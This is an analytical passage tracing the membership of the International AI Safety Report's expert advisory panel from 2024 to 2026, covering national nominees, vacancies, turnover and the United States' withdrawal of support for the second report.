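| Australia | Bronwyn Fox | Fox | Fox | Vacant | Liming Zhu |
| France | Guillaume Avrin | Avrin | Avrin | Avrin | Jonathan Collas (inferred) |
| Ireland | Ciarán Seoighe | Seoighe | Seoighe | Seoighe | Aoife McLysaght (inferred) |
| Kenya | Vacant | Mary Kerema (interim) | Nusu Mwamanzi | Kerema | Kerema |
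| OECD | No seat | No seat | Jerry Sheehan | Audrey Plonk | Plonk |
| Philippines | Vacant | Dominic Ligot | Ligot | Vacant | Leandro Angelo Aguirre (inferred) |
| United Arab Emirates | Marwan Alserkal | Alserkal | Alserkal | Noora AlMalek | AlMalek |
| United Kingdom | Angela McLean | McLean | Chris Johnson | Johnson | Johnson |
| United States | Saif Khan | Khan | Khan | Abby Warren | None listed |

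The February 2024 column comes from a technology blog post, ArnoldIT's *An International AI Panel* (2024), which copied the names the day after they came out. The UK government overwrote its original list when it revised the page in July 2025. The copy includes Bengio as a second entry for Canada, although he is the Chair and not a nominee. The rest looks sound, since its entries for the United States, the UK, China, Japan and the UN match the names that Landi (2024) reported on the day of the launch in *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled*.

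### Vacancies

When the UK launched the panel, the list had 30 names, and Kenya and the Philippines were both marked "Awaiting nomination". The UK government press release promised "32 prominent international figures", and Landi reported that 32 experts had been unveiled, so both figures included the two unfilled seats.

Kenya and the Philippines had filled their seats by May 2024. Bengio listed Dominic Ligot for the Philippines and Mary Kerema of the ICT ministry for Kenya. Kerema's name was marked "Interim", the only such label on any of the lists. All 32 seats had a nominee at that point, as did all 33 in January 2025.

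The UK government's log for the official web page shows no change to the membership list between February 2024 and 4 July 2025. The page presumably showed Kenya and the Philippines as vacant for those 17 months, while two successive reports named their nominees. The reports' contributor pages are the better guide to the membership in that period.

By July 2025 the panel again had two empty seats, because Fox and Ligot had left and Australia and the Philippines had not replaced them. Both countries had a nominee again by the second report. The Philippines is the only country with an empty seat on two of the five lists.

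It is unclear when Australia filled its seat. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) names Liming Zhu as the country's representative for the Key Update of 15 October 2025, which would mean the seat was empty for only a few months. But the department edited that page in June 2026, and the page credits four Australian organisations with contributing to the Key Update, which itself acknowledges only individuals. The same four organisations are among the reviewers of the second report. The department probably reused its text about the second report, so Zhu may have joined the panel later than October.

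### New people in old seats

Most of the turnover came after the first report. Up to January 2025, only the UK and Kenya had replaced a nominee. Six seats then changed between January and July 2025, and five between July 2025 and February 2026. Seats for Australia, the Philippines and the United States changed in both periods. The timing fits both the membership review due after the Paris summit of February 2025 and ordinary job changes. Neither the Secretariat nor the governments seem to have explained any of the replacements.

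Several of the new members came from the same office as their predecessors, so these seats seem to belong to the office, with drafts going to whoever holds the job. At the OECD, Jerry Sheehan was director of the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, and Audrey Plonk, who had replaced him on the panel by July 2025, was a deputy director there. Kenya's seat has stayed with its ICT ministry. Nusu Mwamanzi replaced Kerema in time for the first report, but by July Kerema was back, now without the "Interim" label. The two American nominees both worked at the Department of Commerce.

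The UK's new nominee appears to be lower in rank. Angela McLean was the chief scientific adviser to the whole government, while Chris Johnson advises a single ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But that ministry publishes the report, and the Secretariat uses its email address, so the UK's nominee is now much closer to the people who organise the work. In the United Arab Emirates, the seat passed from Marwan Alserkal, a research analyst in the prime minister's office, to Noora AlMalek, a project manager in the government's AI office.

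### Matching the last names to their seats

The second report lists the participating countries and bodies on its contributor page without their nominees' names. Those names appear only near the end, in the suggested citation, as an alphabetical block of 32 after the senior advisers.

Of those 32 people, 28 were also on the July 2025 list. The four new members, Zhu, Aguirre, Collas and McLysaght, presumably hold the seats of Australia, France, Ireland and the Philippines, since no one else on the list could fill them. The Australian Department of Industry confirms that Zhu holds Australia's seat.

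McLysaght almost certainly has Ireland's seat. According to the Irish Government's *Minister O’Donovan welcomes the appointment of Government Science Advisor*, she is a professor of genetics at Trinity College Dublin who advises ministers on complex policy questions, including AI. Canada, New Zealand and the UK had also given their seats to science advisers, so she would be a natural choice. The announcement does not mention the panel.

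That leaves Leandro Angelo Aguirre and Jonathan Collas for France and the Philippines, but elimination cannot show who holds which seat. The table lists Aguirre under the Philippines and Collas under France, which is a reasonable guess based only on their names.

The citation may also contain mistakes. It lists the computer scientist Edward Felten among the senior advisers, but he is missing from the contributor page. The list of nominees may have a similar mistake, although it has 32 names, the same as the number of listed participants.

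### Same person, new job

Some members stayed on the panel but were listed with different affiliations, so comparing only affiliations overstates the turnover. Mexico's nominee, José Ramón López Portillo, was listed first at Q Element and later at LobsterTel. Seoighe's employer changed from Science Foundation Ireland to Research Ireland, but he remained deputy director general. The UN's Amandeep Gill was listed first as "Tech Envoy" and later as under-secretary-general, and the EU's Juha Heikkilä first under DG Connect, the European Commission's digital department, and later under the European AI Office. The affiliations of Nuria Oliver, Andrea Monti and Crystal Rugege also differ between lists.

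Australia's member changed employers and was later replaced. Fox kept the seat when she left CSIRO for the University of New South Wales. Her successor, Zhu, works at CSIRO, as Fox did when she first held the seat.

### How stable the panel was

Of the 32 people on the panel in May 2024, 25 appear again in the second report. One of the 25, Kerema, was missing from the list in between. The seven who left are Fox, Avrin, Seoighe, Ligot, Alserkal, Khan and McLean.

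That is a high share of members to return after 21 months, and higher than in the groups Bengio appoints himself. The interim report had 26 senior advisers, and 16 of them are on the second report's contributor page. Four of the interim report's 16 writers also wrote for the second report: Rishi Bommasani, Stephen Casper, Vasilios Mavroudis and Kwan Yee Ng.

Of the second report's 32 nominees, 26 had already been on the panel for the interim report or the first report, while 13 of its 33 writers had written for either. Some difference is to be expected, because writing is much more work than commenting, and Bengio had reason to look for different writers when he narrowed the report's subject to emerging risks. A government has little reason to change its nominee as long as that person stays in post and is willing to do the reading. Staying on the panel is also weak evidence of how much someone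 contributed.

### The United States

The United States is the only country that had a nominee and then disappeared from the report. Its first, Saif Khan, advised the Secretary of Commerce on critical and emerging technologies. He was on the panel from the launch and is listed in the first report. Bengio and colleagues finished writing that edition on 5 December 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, and published it nine days after Donald Trump took office. The UK made a point of American participation at the time. The UK Government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* credited the work to 100 experts "put forward by 30 countries including France, China, the USA and UK". (Governments and intergovernmental bodies had actually put forward only 33 of them.)

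American involvement continued for a time after the change of president. The UK government's July 2025 list included Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce who works on AI and technology. She had replaced a policy adviser and was the new administration's nominee for at least part of the time the second report was being prepared.

The second report, published on 3 February 2026, does not list Warren or the United States. In an interview when it came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the report and said it had given feedback on earlier versions. It is not public who wrote that feedback, what changes they requested or whether those changes were accepted.

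The two Key Updates, published in October 2025 and on 25 November 2025, both describe a panel from 30 countries. The second report's 29 countries are the same as those on the July 2025 list, minus the United States, so the figure of 30 must have included it. The United States therefore dropped off the list between 25 November 2025 and 3 February 2026.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Neither Key Update names any panel members, and the sentence about the 30 countries is nearly identical in both, so someone may have copied it from the first into the second. The number also counts seats, including empty ones. The UK still wrote of 30 nations in July 2025, when two of them had nobody on the panel. In November the Secretariat apparently still treated the United States as a participant, but Warren may have stopped reading drafts well before then.

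The United States has not publicly explained the decision, and the Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked about it. The United States may have objected to something in the text, or it may have been withdrawing from international commitments more generally, as when it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026.

The order of events fits more than one explanation. The United States could well have refused the final version, after commenting on drafts, because it was unhappy with the content. But officials may also have reviewed the drafts in good faith until someone more senior decided against any association with the project. If the objection was to particular passages, a recorded dissent like Seoighe's would have been a milder response. The United States does not seem to have chosen that, though the option may no longer have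 been open.

It is also unclear what the United States refused to sign, because the published rules don't call for governments to sign anything. Most likely, it did not want to be listed among the participants. If so, it refused to give an endorsement that the other 29 countries had not formally given either.

The United States is confirmed to have refused to back the report, but not to have left the panel. A country could stay on the panel, keep its nominee and ask for its name to be removed from one edition. Neither Bengio nor the United States appears to have announced that Warren resigned or that the country gave up its seat. Her name is still on the UK government's list, but that list has not been updated since July 2025. Both she and the country are missing from the second report, which suggests a fuller departure. However, that report lists only participants with a nominee and has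 no equivalent of "Awaiting nomination", so the United States would also be missing if its seat were merely empty.

The US government's departure is probably a small practical loss. It had already commented on drafts, and no nominee can block the text. American experts also remained involved. Seven of the second report's 24 senior advisers work at American universities, and several leading American AI companies reviewed the draft. The political loss is greater, because most of the leading AI developers are American and the US government is best placed to regulate them. Bengio responded mildly, saying of understanding AI that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

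### Why "over 30" means 29

A reader of the second report could easily miss that the United States was no longer on the panel. In his foreword, Bengio thanks experts nominated by "over 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations", and the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report used almost the same phrase in its press release, without mentioning the United States. The total is 32, made up of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, although the phrase sounds like more than 30 countries plus some organisations.

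The abstracts are clearer about the number of nominating countries. For the first report, Bengio and colleagues wrote that "Thirty nations, the UN, the OECD, and the EU" had each nominated a representative. In the second, Bengio kept the sentence but changed the number to 29, a figure he repeats on his website. The contributor page also names 29 countries, and the citation has 32 nominees, which shows that the page's list of participants is complete.

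Thirty countries had nominated someone for this edition, counting the United States, which had named Warren. The abstract's figure must include only countries that still had a nominee at publication.

AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, a press release from October 2025, already used the vaguer phrase when the panel still had 30 countries and three organisations, so the phrase was not invented to hide the American absence. It remained accurate when the number of participants fell from 33 to 32, and the Chair's office could describe the panel in the same words as before.

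All 29 countries on the panel in the second report were on the original list of February 2024, and the OECD is the only new participant.

### Since February 2026

The Secretariat does not appear to have announced any new nominee, or a return by the United States, since the second report came out. It may be between panels. Both Key Updates referred to the panel "to the 2026 International AI Safety Report", which may mean that each full edition has its own panel, and the Australian government's web pages, edited in June 2026, describe Zhu's role in the past tense.
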